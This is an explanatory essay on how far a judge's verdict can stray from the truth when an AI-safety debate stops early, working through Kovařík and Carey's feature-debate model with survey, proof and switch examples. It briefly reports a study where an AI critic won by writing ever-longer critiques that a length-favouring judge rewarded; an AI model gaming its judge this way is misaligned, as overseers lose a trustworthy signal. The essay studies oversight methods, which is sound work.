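# How reliably a judge can decide from a debate that stops early

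## What a truncated debate is and how its error is measured

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that a human supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the system that convinces the judge earns the reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer check directly. Because a judge has limited time, most debates are truncated, meaning that they stop after a fixed or chosen number of arguments, before the debaters have made all the relevant ones. How far the verdict can be from the truth depends on how the missing arguments would have affected the judge, and measuring this error requires a model of the debate, the judge and the truth.

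### The 2018 proposal

Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each debater benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, with one model arguing against a copy of itself. After training, users can ask for an answer without the debate. The method depends on the empirical assumption that telling a lie in such a game is harder than refuting one.

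Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stops after Bob's first statement picks Bali without considering the passport, and one who stops a statement later picks Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. In the ideal game neither happens, because the debate runs until one side sees that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

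Debates of this sort can be fairly short even when the full case is enormous, because a debate follows a single path down the tree of all points, replies, and replies to those replies. If both debaters are strong, each picks the branch that serves it best, so the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

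Debates still need a length limit, because human time is expensive and a person may lose track of a long argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. Short statements also give a manipulative system less opportunity to influence the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to attack the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Caps of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also cut off explanations that might have helped the judge. A longer debate is therefore not necessarily more accurate, at least when the judge favours long answers.

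The 2018 proposal requires only that the limit be long enough that, by the final statement, further argument would no longer sway the judge. If the time is plainly too short, the judge should reward a debater who admits this and defends the admission. The proposal does not quantify how wrong the verdict may be when a debate stops too soon and nobody admits it.

### The debate game and its error

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, defined the terms needed to measure a truncated debate's error. Their debate game works as follows.

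1. A world *w* comes at random from a known distribution over possible worlds, the prior. Both debaters see *w* in full. The judge does not.
2. The debaters hear the question and choose their answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, at the same time.
3. They alternate arguments until a stopping rule ends the exchange.
4. The judge makes one check on the world, such as looking up a disputed fact.
5. The debaters receive payoffs that sum to zero.
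6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff wins, with a coin toss for ties.

The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the true answer in *w*. The designer chooses the stopping rule, which can either end every debate after *N* rounds, with one argument from each side per round, or let the judge stop the debate once neither side is saying anything relevant.

A debate is truth-promoting within ε in a given world if its error there is at most ε whenever both sides play as well as possible. By default, Kovařík and Carey require this in every world the prior allows, but they also define a weaker version that only requires the average error over worlds to be at most ε. All three versions assume optimal play, so they measure the error that comes from the rules and the judge, not any further error from debaters' mistakes.

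An "argument" in this general game could be anything, which makes the game too loose to calculate with, so Kovařík and Carey work mostly with a simpler version, the feature debate. A world in this version is a long list of elementary facts, called features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on those features. Each argument reveals the true value of one unrevealed feature, and the debate ends after *N* rounds, or 2*N* arguments. The model leaves out lying because the judge can verify any single feature. Lying would be a bad move if the opponent pointed out the false claim and the judge checked and punished it.

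The judge in this model knows the prior and updates on each revealed feature without error. The judge ends up with the posterior mean, which is the average value of the answer over all worlds that fit what the debaters have revealed. But the judge treats the features as if they had turned up by chance, ignoring that two interested parties picked them.

The judge ends with a belief *b*. Debater 1 receives |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁| and debater 2 receives the negative of that, so whoever answered closer to *b* wins. The truth affects this payoff only through its influence on *b*.

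What does it mean to play such a game as well as possible? One debater has given the higher answer and wants *b* high, the other wants it low, and each can reason backwards from the end. The last speaker will reveal whichever remaining feature moves the belief furthest in the favourable direction. The speaker before that knows this, and picks the feature that leaves the least damaging final reply. Carry the reasoning back to the opening argument and it yields one final belief that both sides can foresee. Neither can do better alone against an opponent who reasons equally well. If the high side speaks first, that belief is

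max over *i*₁, min over *i*₂, …, max over *i*₂ₙ₋₁, min over *i*₂ₙ, of *b*(*i*₁, …, *i*₂ₙ),

where *i*₁, *i*₂ and so on are the features the debaters reveal in turn, and *n* is the number of rounds. If the low side speaks first, max and min change places, and the result is at least as high, since speaking second never hurts in this model. Kovařík and Carey toss a coin for the order and prove that the optimal answers are then exactly those between the two beliefs. The debate's error in a given world is the distance from the truth to whichever of the two lies farther away.

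### A survey of four people

Suppose the question is what share of four survey respondents said "yes". The true replies are yes, yes, yes and no, so the right answer is 0.75. Before the debate, the judge thinks each reply is equally likely to be yes or no, regardless of the others. A debater may also choose to reveal one of many irrelevant features instead of a reply, such as the weather on the day of the survey.

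The judge counts a revealed yes as 1, a revealed no as 0 and an unrevealed reply as ½, then adds these values and divides by four. In a one-round debate, the high side reveals a yes and the low side reveals the only no, so the judge's belief is (1 + 0 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.5. In a second round, the high side reveals another yes. The low side has no second no, and revealing any other reply would hurt its case, so it says something irrelevant. The belief is now (1 + 1 + 0 + ½)/4 = 0.625. In a third round, the high side reveals the last yes and the belief reaches 0.75. Order makes no difference here, because each reply moves the belief by one eighth whenever it is revealed.

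So the error is 0.25 after one round, 0.125 after two and zero after three. The winning answer is off by the same amount as the judge's estimate. In the one-round debate, a debater who truthfully answers 0.75 against an opponent who answers 0.5 receives |0.5 − 0.5| − |0.5 − 0.75| = −0.25 and loses. The true answer would still beat an answer of 0.2, but it loses to 0.5 because 0.5 matches the judge's estimate after one round.

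Other sets of replies give other errors, and that is where the three versions of truth-promotion come apart:

| Rounds | Belief when the replies are yes, yes, yes, no | Error in that world | Largest error in any world | Average error over all worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

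The error is largest in worlds where all the replies agree. With four yeses, the low side never helps, and the high side needs four turns to present them all. The error falls steadily down the table because each reply counts a little by itself in this question. For some questions, no argument helps until the debaters have made every one.

Debate error measures how far the verdict is from the truth, not how much the debate helped. In the first row, the judge believed 0.5 before the debate and still believes 0.5 after one round, so a judge who skipped this debate would have had the same error of 0.25.

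The second row also depends on the judge being naive. When the low side starts talking about the weather, a more suspicious judge would guess that it has run out of noes, conclude that the last reply is a yes, and reach 0.75 a round early.

Debates of the same length can produce very different amounts of error depending on how the judge decides, as an older model in economics shows. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) considers a question with five equally weighted aspects, each favouring one of two outcomes. The correct outcome is the one that most aspects favour. The debaters cannot lie, and the listener has time for only two arguments in total. Error is the number of the 32 possible states in which the listener chooses wrongly. If one debater speaks and can win with any two favourable aspects, the listener errs in 10 states. If the two aspects must both come from the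 first three or both from the last two, the listener errs in four. Under the best rule, one debater argues, the other replies, and the listener accepts only certain replies to each argument, which reduces the errors to three. Kovařík and Carey's error figures therefore describe a truncated debate before one particular judge, who takes every argument at face value.

Experiments need a simpler measure, since nobody can compute optimal play for people or language models. With two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, the debate error of a single debate is either 0 or 1, and its average is the share of wrong verdicts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about short stories that the judges had not read. The judges chose correctly 84 percent of the time, an average error of 0.16. But the experimenters assigned the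 sides, so one debater always had to defend the wrong answer, and the figure reflects the skill of those particular debaters. Kenton and colleagues measure the judge's agreement with the truth with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one who does no better than chance.

### Three things a limit can cut

People speak of "short" debates in at least three senses, and results about one do not carry over to the others.

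A debate is truncated when the number of arguments is limited, and in a feature debate *N* sets that limit. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each debater three turns and asked for at most 100 words a turn, to keep their human judges attentive. Kenton and colleagues judged after two turns (a solution and a critique) or three (with a rebuttal). In the short-story debates, the judge decided when to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus a penalty of 0.05 for each extra round, so another round improved the expected score only if the judge expected to learn more than about a twentieth of a bit from it. Michael and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that in an endless debate the debaters could reveal the entire story, and the judge would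 know as much as they did. The quotes in a round could cover at most about 1.8 percent of an average story.

A protocol can instead limit how much of the transcript the judge reads, while letting the debaters write as much as they like. In the protocols of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out a complete argument step by step, and the judge consults human judgment only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of the judge's reading called debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge has to inspect to decide correctly. The definition does not limit the length of the debate.

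That number can be very low. Suppose a circuit of about a million logic gates can carry out a calculation, and Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts all the outputs or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's address, which takes 20 bits, and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take three more. The judge can decide without error from these 23 bits, provided that Bob can find the mistake if there is one and that the judge reads the bits correctly. The debaters have said everything relevant, but the judge leaves most of it unread, relying on Bob's incentive to point out a mistake.

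Finally, a limit can cut a debate's depth. The debaters break a claim into smaller sub-claims, choose one, break that down, and stop after a set number of levels. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large change to a piece of software that narrows to one function, then to one step in that function, then to the behaviour of one library, until the judge only has to check which version of the library is in use. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a person judges whatever sub-claim the debate has reached at depth *d*. If each claim is broken into ten sub-claims, there are 1,000 claims after three levels, and the judge looks at one of them. If *d* is too small, that claim may still be too big to judge.

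Silence also has a different meaning when debaters can challenge each other's claims. Irving and colleagues describe a game about a hidden photograph in which each debater may reveal a single pixel. If Alice claims that a pixel is green, Bob could expose a lie by revealing it. If he doesn't, he in effect concedes the claim, and the judge learns the colour without seeing the pixel. A feature debate has no such move, so the judge's belief about an unrevealed feature stays at the prior.

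## Questions that need every argument before any of them helps

In the survey of four people, each round tended to bring the judge a little closer to the truth. Many questions don't work this way. If the judge has checked fourteen of a proof's fifteen steps, the proof may still be wrong, and rechecking the fourteen won't settle it. Kovařík and Carey use questions like this to find out how large the error of a truncated feature debate can get. The error can be very large even when the debate is only one round too short.

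### Two final beliefs and the answers between them

Under optimal play, the final belief is *L* if the high side speaks first and *H* if the low side does, where *H* is at least as high as *L*. Lemma 8 in Kovařík and Carey states that the best answers are those from *L* to *H*, and an example shows why.

Suppose *L* is 0.4 and *H* is 0.7. A coin toss decides who speaks first, so each belief is equally likely. The debater with the higher answer then receives:

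| Higher answer | Lower answer | Payoff if the belief is 0.4 | Payoff if the belief is 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A debater's average payoff is the opponent's distance from the interval minus the debater's own distance, which is zero for an answer inside the interval. (The proof in Kovařík and Carey has half this payoff, a slip that doesn't affect the lemma.) Two answers inside the interval do equally well on average, since each wins when its own side speaks last. If either answer is outside, the one closer to the interval does better. So whatever the opponent says, a debater does best by answering somewhere between *L* and *H*.

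The calculation doesn't use the true answer, which may lie outside the interval. If the true answer is 0.5, the least accurate of the best answers is 0.7, and the error is 0.2. If the true answer is 0.9, the least accurate is 0.4, and the error is 0.5. In that second case, a debater who truthfully says 0.9 loses on average to anyone who answers between 0.4 and 0.7. The error is always at least half the distance between *L* and *H*, so a verdict that depends heavily on who speaks last is a warning sign. A verdict that doesn't depend on who speaks last can still be wrong, because *L* and *H* can coincide at a belief far from the truth.

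### When one side has enough turns

Suppose the answer depends on *K* features and the debate has *N* rounds. If *K* is no larger than *N*, either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. The high side can therefore ensure that the final belief is no lower than the truth, and the low side can ensure that it is no higher. *L* and *H* both equal the true answer, and the error is zero. This is Proposition 9 in Kovařík and Carey.

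The proposition compares *K* with the number of turns one side gets, which is half the number of arguments in the debate. It leaves out the other side's turns because that side may have no reason to help, as with the low side in a survey where everyone says yes.

The result also doesn't depend on the judge's prior. A judge who starts with badly wrong beliefs about the features still gets the right answer once one side has revealed every feature that matters, because nothing is left to guess. The result is hard to apply in practice because people seldom know how many features a question depends on.

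### A proof in which every step must be right

Suppose a judge has to estimate how likely it is that all *K* steps of a proof are right, and each argument shows the judge one step. Before the debate, the judge gives each step a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others. The claim that all the steps are right is a conjunction, meaning that it holds only if all its parts hold.

Suppose every step is in fact right, so that the true answer is 1. The high side shows the judge one step per round, and each doubles the judge's belief. The low side has no wrong step to point to, and showing a right one would help its opponent, so it talks about something irrelevant. After *N* rounds, *K* − *N* steps remain unseen, and the judge gives each of them a probability of one half. The final belief is therefore (½)^(*K* − *N*), whoever speaks first. With five rounds, the results are:

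| Steps in the proof | Belief before the debate | Belief after five rounds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The high side has turns for five arguments, one for each step of the proof. If a correct proof has five steps, the judge's error is zero. If it has six, the error is a half, because the judge's belief that the proof is right only reaches 0.5 without an argument for the last step. With fifteen steps, the judge ends up almost certain that the correct proof is wrong, and a debater who calls it certainly wrong beats one who calls it certainly right. The five arguments still multiply the judge's belief by 32, but that belief starts out very small.

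Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair, because one side needs so much more time than the other. If a step is wrong, the low side shows it to the judge, the belief drops to zero, and the debate is over after one argument. If no step is wrong, the high side has to go through all of them. (As in the survey, a more suspicious judge would do better.)

The error is therefore large only in the world where every step is right. How much that matters depends on how common such worlds are. For fifteen steps at even odds, only one proof in 32,768 is entirely right, and the average error over all proofs is about 0.00003. The even odds are a convenience, though, and proofs that anyone bothers to debate are usually better than that. Here is the same five-round debate about fifteen steps, with a judge who knows the true chance that a step is right:

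| Chance that a step is right | Share of proofs with no wrong step | Belief after five rounds if no step is wrong | Average error over all proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The average is worst when each step is about 95 percent reliable. Nearly half of the proofs are right, but the judge still has a lot of doubt because ten steps are unseen. If steps are much less reliable, there are hardly any correct proofs to misjudge, and if they are much more reliable, the judge can safely assume the unseen ones are correct.

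Later work by Li and colleagues also treats conjunctions as hard. It measures how easily false sub-claims can overturn a conclusion. The measure is *n* for a conjunction of *n* true sub-claims, but only 4 for a majority vote in which two thirds of the sub-claims are in favour. A narrow majority is nearly as fragile as a conjunction. If Alice says that exactly 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper among the 50 overturns her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, a debater who relies on a claim this sensitive loses.

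### How the error can reach 1

Proposition 10 in Kovařík and Carey covers the case where the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, one more than a side can reveal. The error can then be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world and ½ on average over all worlds.

In the proof example, the judge's error is less than 1. With six steps and five rounds, the judge stops at 0.5, because the one unseen step has an even chance of being right. To get an error of 1, Kovařík and Carey use features that can take any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and count a feature as true only if its value is exactly 1. The probability of that exact value is zero, so while any relevant feature is hidden, the judge's belief in the conjunction is also zero. If all the features do equal 1, the conjunction is true but the judge still answers 0, which is an error of 1.

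That world has probability zero, so the judge had good reason to dismiss it, but it still produces the maximal error. It counts because the definition of truth-promotion covers every world in the prior's support, and a world is in the support if every region around it, however small, has positive probability.

The abrupt rule that 0.999 is false and 1 is true isn't essential either. Suppose the answer is the product of all the relevant features, each raised to the 99th power. It changes smoothly with the features but is close to zero unless all of them are very near 1. One hidden feature contributes an average factor of 1/100, so the judge believes 0.01 when the truth is 1. A larger exponent brings the error closer to 1. Kovařík and Carey also suggest, in their appendix, multiplying fair yes/no features, but this repeats the six-step proof and gives an error of only 0.5. With yes/no features,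 the error comes close to 1 only if true ones are rare. If each has a 1 percent chance of being true, one hidden feature leaves the judge's belief at 0.01.

### A lamp with six switches

The average error of ½ comes from a different question, whether a lamp with six switches is lit. The lamp is lit if an odd number of switches are up. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and each argument reveals the position of one switch.

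Before the debate, the judge gives a probability of ½ that the lamp is on. It stays at ½ through the first five switches, because the sixth is equally likely to be up or down and, once the other five are known, determines whether the lamp is on. In the proof, each argument at least doubled the judge's belief, but here the belief doesn't change until the sixth argument, which makes the judge certain.

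In a five-round debate, neither side can reveal all six switches alone. The side that the truth would hurt can talk about other things, so the judge's belief stays at ½ whichever side speaks first. The judge's only best answer is then ½, which is off by ½ in all 64 worlds because the lamp is either lit or unlit. The six-step proof goes wrong in only one of the 64 worlds.

Five rounds contain ten arguments, and one honest witness could settle the question about the six switches in six statements. The debate fails because half of its arguments come from a debater who doesn't want the question settled, which leaves only five for the other debater. A debate of *N* rounds fails for the same reason on any such question with between *N* + 1 and 2*N* relevant features. With more than 2*N* features, even two cooperative speakers would run out of time.

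Mathematicians call the odd-or-even question parity, and how hard it is depends on the rules of the debate. Some rules let debaters make claims about whole groups of switches and challenge each other's claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that under such rules, if the debaters can find any mistake, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the number of switches.

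A small change to the prior makes the judge confident as well as wrong. Suppose each switch has only a 1 percent chance of being up. If *m* switches are still hidden, the chance that an odd number of them are up is (1 − 0.98^*m*)/2, which is about 0.05 for five switches. The judge is therefore fairly sure that the hidden switches won't change the answer, and accepts the one that the revealed switches imply.

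Now suppose all six switches are up. The judge starts at 0.06, fairly sure that the lamp is off. Revealing the switches one at a time moves the belief to 0.95, 0.04, 0.97, 0.02, 0.99 and finally 0, which is correct because six is an even number. With each switch, the judge reverses the verdict and becomes more confident.

In a short debate, the last speaker chooses the judge's final belief. If the current belief suits them, they can make an irrelevant remark that leaves it unchanged, and if not, they can reveal one more switch to reverse it. In a one-round debate about these six switches, *L* is 0.06 and *H* is 0.95. The lamp is off, so the error is 0.95. As the chance that a switch is up shrinks towards zero, *L* approaches 0 and *H* approaches 1. Kovařík and Carey compare this to a judge who finds every new argument so persuasive that the most recent speaker always wins.

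### Has the judge been misled?

When the paper appeared, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI alignment research, objected that some of these results are not failures. With fair switches, the judge's probability starts and ends at ½, so the debate neither helps nor harms. The commenter argued that debate doesn't need to work on every question as long as it doesn't mislead the judge about the ones it can't settle. They preferred to measure whether the judge's beliefs became more accurate during the debate, and hoped that a natural-language debate too short to give evidence either way would end with something like an admission of that.

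One of the authors replied that the definition was written for a different situation, in which a person has an opinion about a question but trusts it too little to act on it. The person then watches a debate, becomes convinced and acts. That person cares about whether the verdict is true. The author accepted that the other measure could be right for other uses.

For the fair switches, I think the commenter has the stronger argument, at least if the debaters may answer with any number from 0 to 1. A verdict of ½ won't convince anyone to act. But if the designer allows only yes or no and the debaters give opposite answers, the judge's belief of ½ produces a tie. A coin toss then settles the debate, and the user gets a definite answer that is wrong half the time.

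Kovařík and Carey mention an extension that a designer could use instead, which lets the judge throw out uninformative debates. This would work for the fair switches. It is harder to apply to the fifteen-step proof at even odds, where the judge's belief goes from 0.00003 to 0.001 if every step is right and to 0 if one is wrong. Neither debate moves the judge much, so a rule that discards such debates would throw out the correct verdicts along with the wrong one.

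The commenter's other objection was about the judge who keeps changing sides. Six switches that each have a 1 percent chance of being raised are all raised in only one world in a trillion. It is reasonable for a judge to be constantly surprised in such a world, but debates in worlds drawn from the prior should produce little surprise. This is consistent with the results for the one-round debate, where the error averages about 0.05 over all worlds, even if the debaters always choose the least accurate of their best answers, compared with 0.11 for a judge who skips the debate.

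The author agreed, and added that the same thing happens in ordinary worlds if the judge's prior is wrong. Suppose the switches are up half the time, but the judge still thinks they are up 1 percent of the time. Most worlds then contain several raised switches, which the last speaker can use to reverse the verdict. The average error can then reach 0.85, compared with 0.5 for a judge who skipped the debate, so the debate can do harm even by the commenter's own measure.

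The proof is sensitive to the prior in the same way. Suppose 99 percent of steps are right. A judge who knows this has an average error of 0.08 after five rounds on fifteen steps. A judge who thinks the figure is 95 percent has an average error of 0.35, and one who thinks it is 50 percent has an error of 0.86. Even mistaking 99 percent for 95 raises the error this much because the judge repeats the mistake for each of the ten unseen steps.

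The commenter replied that every method of aligning AI has to assume that the information people provide is correct to some extent. That is fair, but how much has to be assumed depends on where the debate stops. The judge who thinks the figure is 95 percent is less confident in a correct proof than the judge who knows the true figure. The gap is zero with no unseen steps, 0.04 with one, and 0.31 with ten.

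The commenter also pointed out that the proof and the switches become easy once debaters can challenge each other's claims, and the author agreed. But the author meant the examples to illustrate general problems, and expected those problems to return in other forms under other rules. For any judge and any set of rules, there is probably some limit to how much a debater can explain, and a true claim that needs more explanation than that will lose. It would help if a debater could convince the judge that a question is too hard to explain in the time available, but it is difficult to allow this argument without letting it win on every question, including the easy ones.

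## Arguments whose importance declines at a known rate

In the examples of the proof and the lamp, the last argument can matter as much as the first. In many practical questions, some arguments matter much less than others. If two debaters disagree about what a house will cost to build, the land and the walls matter a lot, and the door handles hardly matter. A judge who has checked the big items can stop early, because the door handles won't change the total by more than a few hundred dollars. If everyone knows in advance how much each remaining item could change the total, the judge can add up those amounts to get a limit on the error from stopping early.

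### The features left over

The features are numbered from most to least important. Feature *i* has importance *c*ᵢ if changing it alone never changes the answer by more than *c*ᵢ. If several features change at once, the answer changes by at most the sum of their importances. This follows from changing them one at a time if the list is finite, but is an extra assumption if the list is infinite. The debaters and the judge know every *c*ᵢ before the debate starts.

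In a debate of *N* rounds, either side has enough turns to reveal the *N* most important features by itself. If the high side does this, the worlds that the judge still considers possible differ from the real one only in the less important features, so their answers are all within *c*_(*N*+1) + *c*_(*N*+2) + … of the truth. The judge's belief is an average of those answers, so it is within the same distance. The high side can therefore keep the final belief from falling more than this sum below the truth, and the low side can keep it from rising more than this sum above. Since the best answers lie between the two possible final beliefs, the debate error is at most this sum.

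This argument doesn't use the judge's prior, so unlike in the fifteen-step proof, even a judge with badly wrong expectations about the hidden features can't be off by more than the leftover sum.

Such a judge can still come close to that limit. Suppose the answer is the sum of the importances of all the true features, and every feature is true, but the judge expects true features to be extremely rare. If the high side reveals the top *N* and the low side reveals nothing relevant, the judge's belief falls short by almost the whole leftover sum. A judge who gives each feature an even chance falls short by half of it, as in the four-person survey. Each reply there has an importance of ¼, so the bound after one round is 0.75, and the largest error in any world is 0.375.

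### How fast the importance has to fall

It isn't enough for each argument to matter less than the one before.

| Importance of feature *i* | First three features | Bound after 5 rounds | Bound after 10 rounds | Rounds needed for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2^*i* | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/1,024 | 7 |
| 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) | 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/11 | 99 |
| 1/*i*, unlimited list | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | none | none | no number is enough |

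In the first row, the features after any point add up to exactly as much as the last one before it, so each round halves the bound. In the second row, 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) equals 1/*i* − 1/(*i* + 1), so in the sum from feature 6 onwards, everything cancels except 1/6. The second feature matters less than in the first row, but the later ones matter far more.

In the third row, the leftover sum is infinite however long the debate lasts. Even a list of fifteen features is too long for five rounds, because the last ten add up to 1.03, more than the answer's full range of 0 to 1. Suppose the answer is the sum of 1/*i* over all true features, capped at 1, and the true ones are numbers 100 to 271. Their sum is slightly more than 1, so the right answer is 1. The high side can reveal only five of them, worth about 0.05 in total. A judge who expects true features to be rare will therefore answer close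 to 0.05, missing that the 172 small contributions add up to a strong case.

Numerical analysts use similar bounds to decide how many variables a calculation can ignore. *Truncation Dimension for Function Approximation* (Kritzer, Pillichshammer and Wasilkowski, 2016) studies functions of very many variables and how many of those variables to keep when the calculation sets the rest to zero. When the weight of variable *j* is 1/*j*³, keeping 12 variables is enough for an error of 0.001, and 198 for an error of one millionth. When the weight is 1/*j*⁵, those numbers drop to 4 and 18. The paper measures error as a kind of average over inputs, so the counts don't apply directly to a debate, but they depend on the rate of decline in the same way.

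### One binary digit per argument

So far, one argument has been enough to reveal a whole feature. Sometimes an argument reveals only part of one, as when the judge learns which city a person lives in but not the address. Kovařík and Carey model this by writing each feature's value as a binary number and letting each argument reveal one digit. The debaters have to reveal a feature's digits in order, and each digit halves the interval in which the value could lie. If the value is 0.6, the judge learns from the first binary digit that it lies between 0.5 and 1, and from the second that it lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

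Partial knowledge of a feature is only useful if small changes in the feature have small effects on the answer. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant *L* if its value never changes by more than *L* times the distance between two inputs. (This *L* is not the lower of the two final beliefs, which had the same letter earlier.) Kovařík and Carey measure the distance between two worlds *w* and *w*′ as

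½|*w*₁ − *w*₁′| + ¼|*w*₂ − *w*₂′| + ⅛|*w*₃ − *w*₃′| + …

Feature *i* therefore has an importance of at most *L*/2^*i*, and narrowing its value to half its range halves how much it can still change the answer. These weights were chosen for convenience, and other known weights give bounds of the same kind.

Their Proposition 13 puts the error after *N* rounds at no more than *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. To prove it, they have one debater reveal digits in blocks. The first block is a digit of feature 1. The second is a digit of feature 1 and one of feature 2, the third is a digit each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After four blocks, or ten rounds, the judge's remaining uncertainty looks like this:

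| Feature | Digits revealed | Width of the remaining interval | Weight | Possible effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/2 | *L*/32 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | *L*/32 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | *L*/32 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 | *L*/32 |
| All later ones | 0 | 1 | 1/16 in total | *L*/16 |

The effects add up to 6*L*/32, or 0.1875*L*. After *n* blocks, which take *n*(*n* + 1)/2 rounds, each of the first *n* features can still change the answer by *L*/2^(*n*+1), and all the later ones together by *L*/2^*n*. The total is

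*L*(*n* + 2)/2^(*n*+1).

Both debaters can follow this plan, so the error is at most this much, by the same reasoning as before.

The last step of the published proof is wrong. It replaces (*n* + 2)/2^(*n*+1) with 2*n*/2^(*n*+1), and then with 1/2^*n*, as if each were at least as large as the one before. But 2*n*/2^(*n*+1) equals *n*/2^*n*, which is larger than 1/2^*n* when *n* > 1. The original expression, (*n* + 2)/2^(*n*+1), is also larger than 1/2^*n* for every *n* ≥ 1. At ten rounds the stated formula gives 0.125*L*, but the derivation only supports 0.1875*L*.

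A better proof can't close this gap for every judge. Let the answer be ½*w*₁ + ¼*w*₂ + ⅛*w*₃ + …, so that *L* is 1, and suppose every digit of every feature is 1 but the judge expects nearly all of them to be 0. The high side reveals the ten most valuable digits, the ten in the table. The low side reveals digits of features so far down the list that their weights are close to zero. The judge then estimates the answer at about 0.81 when it is actually 1, an error of nearly 0.19.

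The formula is correct at every length for a judge who thinks each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. That judge's error is at most half the remaining uncertainty, or about 0.094*L* after ten rounds.

For long debates, the stated rate holds whatever the judge expects. The proof assumes that only √*N* blocks fit in *N* rounds, but about √(2*N*) do, and this undercount eventually offsets the mistake. If digits from an unfinished block also count, the derivation does at least as well as the stated formula from 51 rounds onwards. At 100 rounds it gives 0.00064*L*, compared with 0.00098*L* from the formula.

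The correction matters less than the number of rounds needed to reveal the digits. When *L* is 1, reaching a bound of 0.01 takes 47 rounds if each argument reveals one digit, and seven if each reveals a whole feature.

### The answer needs to have degrees

Suppose the question about the house is whether it will cost more than $400,000. If everything else comes to $399,900, the door handles decide the answer. For a yes/no question, a feature either can flip the answer in some possible world or can't in any, so its importance is 1 or 0 and doesn't decline gradually. Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied how much a judge has to read to answer questions of this kind. They showed that if the answer depends on all of *n* bits, the judge has to inspect at least about log₂ *n* bits, even with ideal debaters.

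Debating the amount first can therefore help. If the judge's estimate is $350,000 and the remaining items, such as door handles, can't change it by more than $10,000, the house will stay under $400,000 and those items don't need to be debated. If the estimate is $395,000, the debate has stopped too soon to settle the yes/no question, although the cost estimate may still be good.

### Measurements, surveys, documents and morals

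Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates have arguments of limited importance. A debate about a number read off a good instrument is about the clearest case. Each decimal place matters a tenth as much as the one before, and after three places the rest can add at most 0.001.

The quantity itself is harder to determine than the reading. Physicists recently repeated a French experiment from the early 2000s that measured the strength of gravity. According to Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*, the work took about ten years, and the new value is 0.0235 percent lower than the French one. Both teams reported more than four digits, but their values already differ in the fourth. The physicists also found effects that nobody had accounted for, including one from air pressure. An overlooked effect like that can change several digits at once, so it belongs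 much higher on the list than the last decimal place.

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compares 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and finds that results disagree by five times their stated uncertainty up to 100,000 times as often as a bell curve predicts. A debater who treats the published uncertainty as the most that further evidence could change a result would often be wrong.

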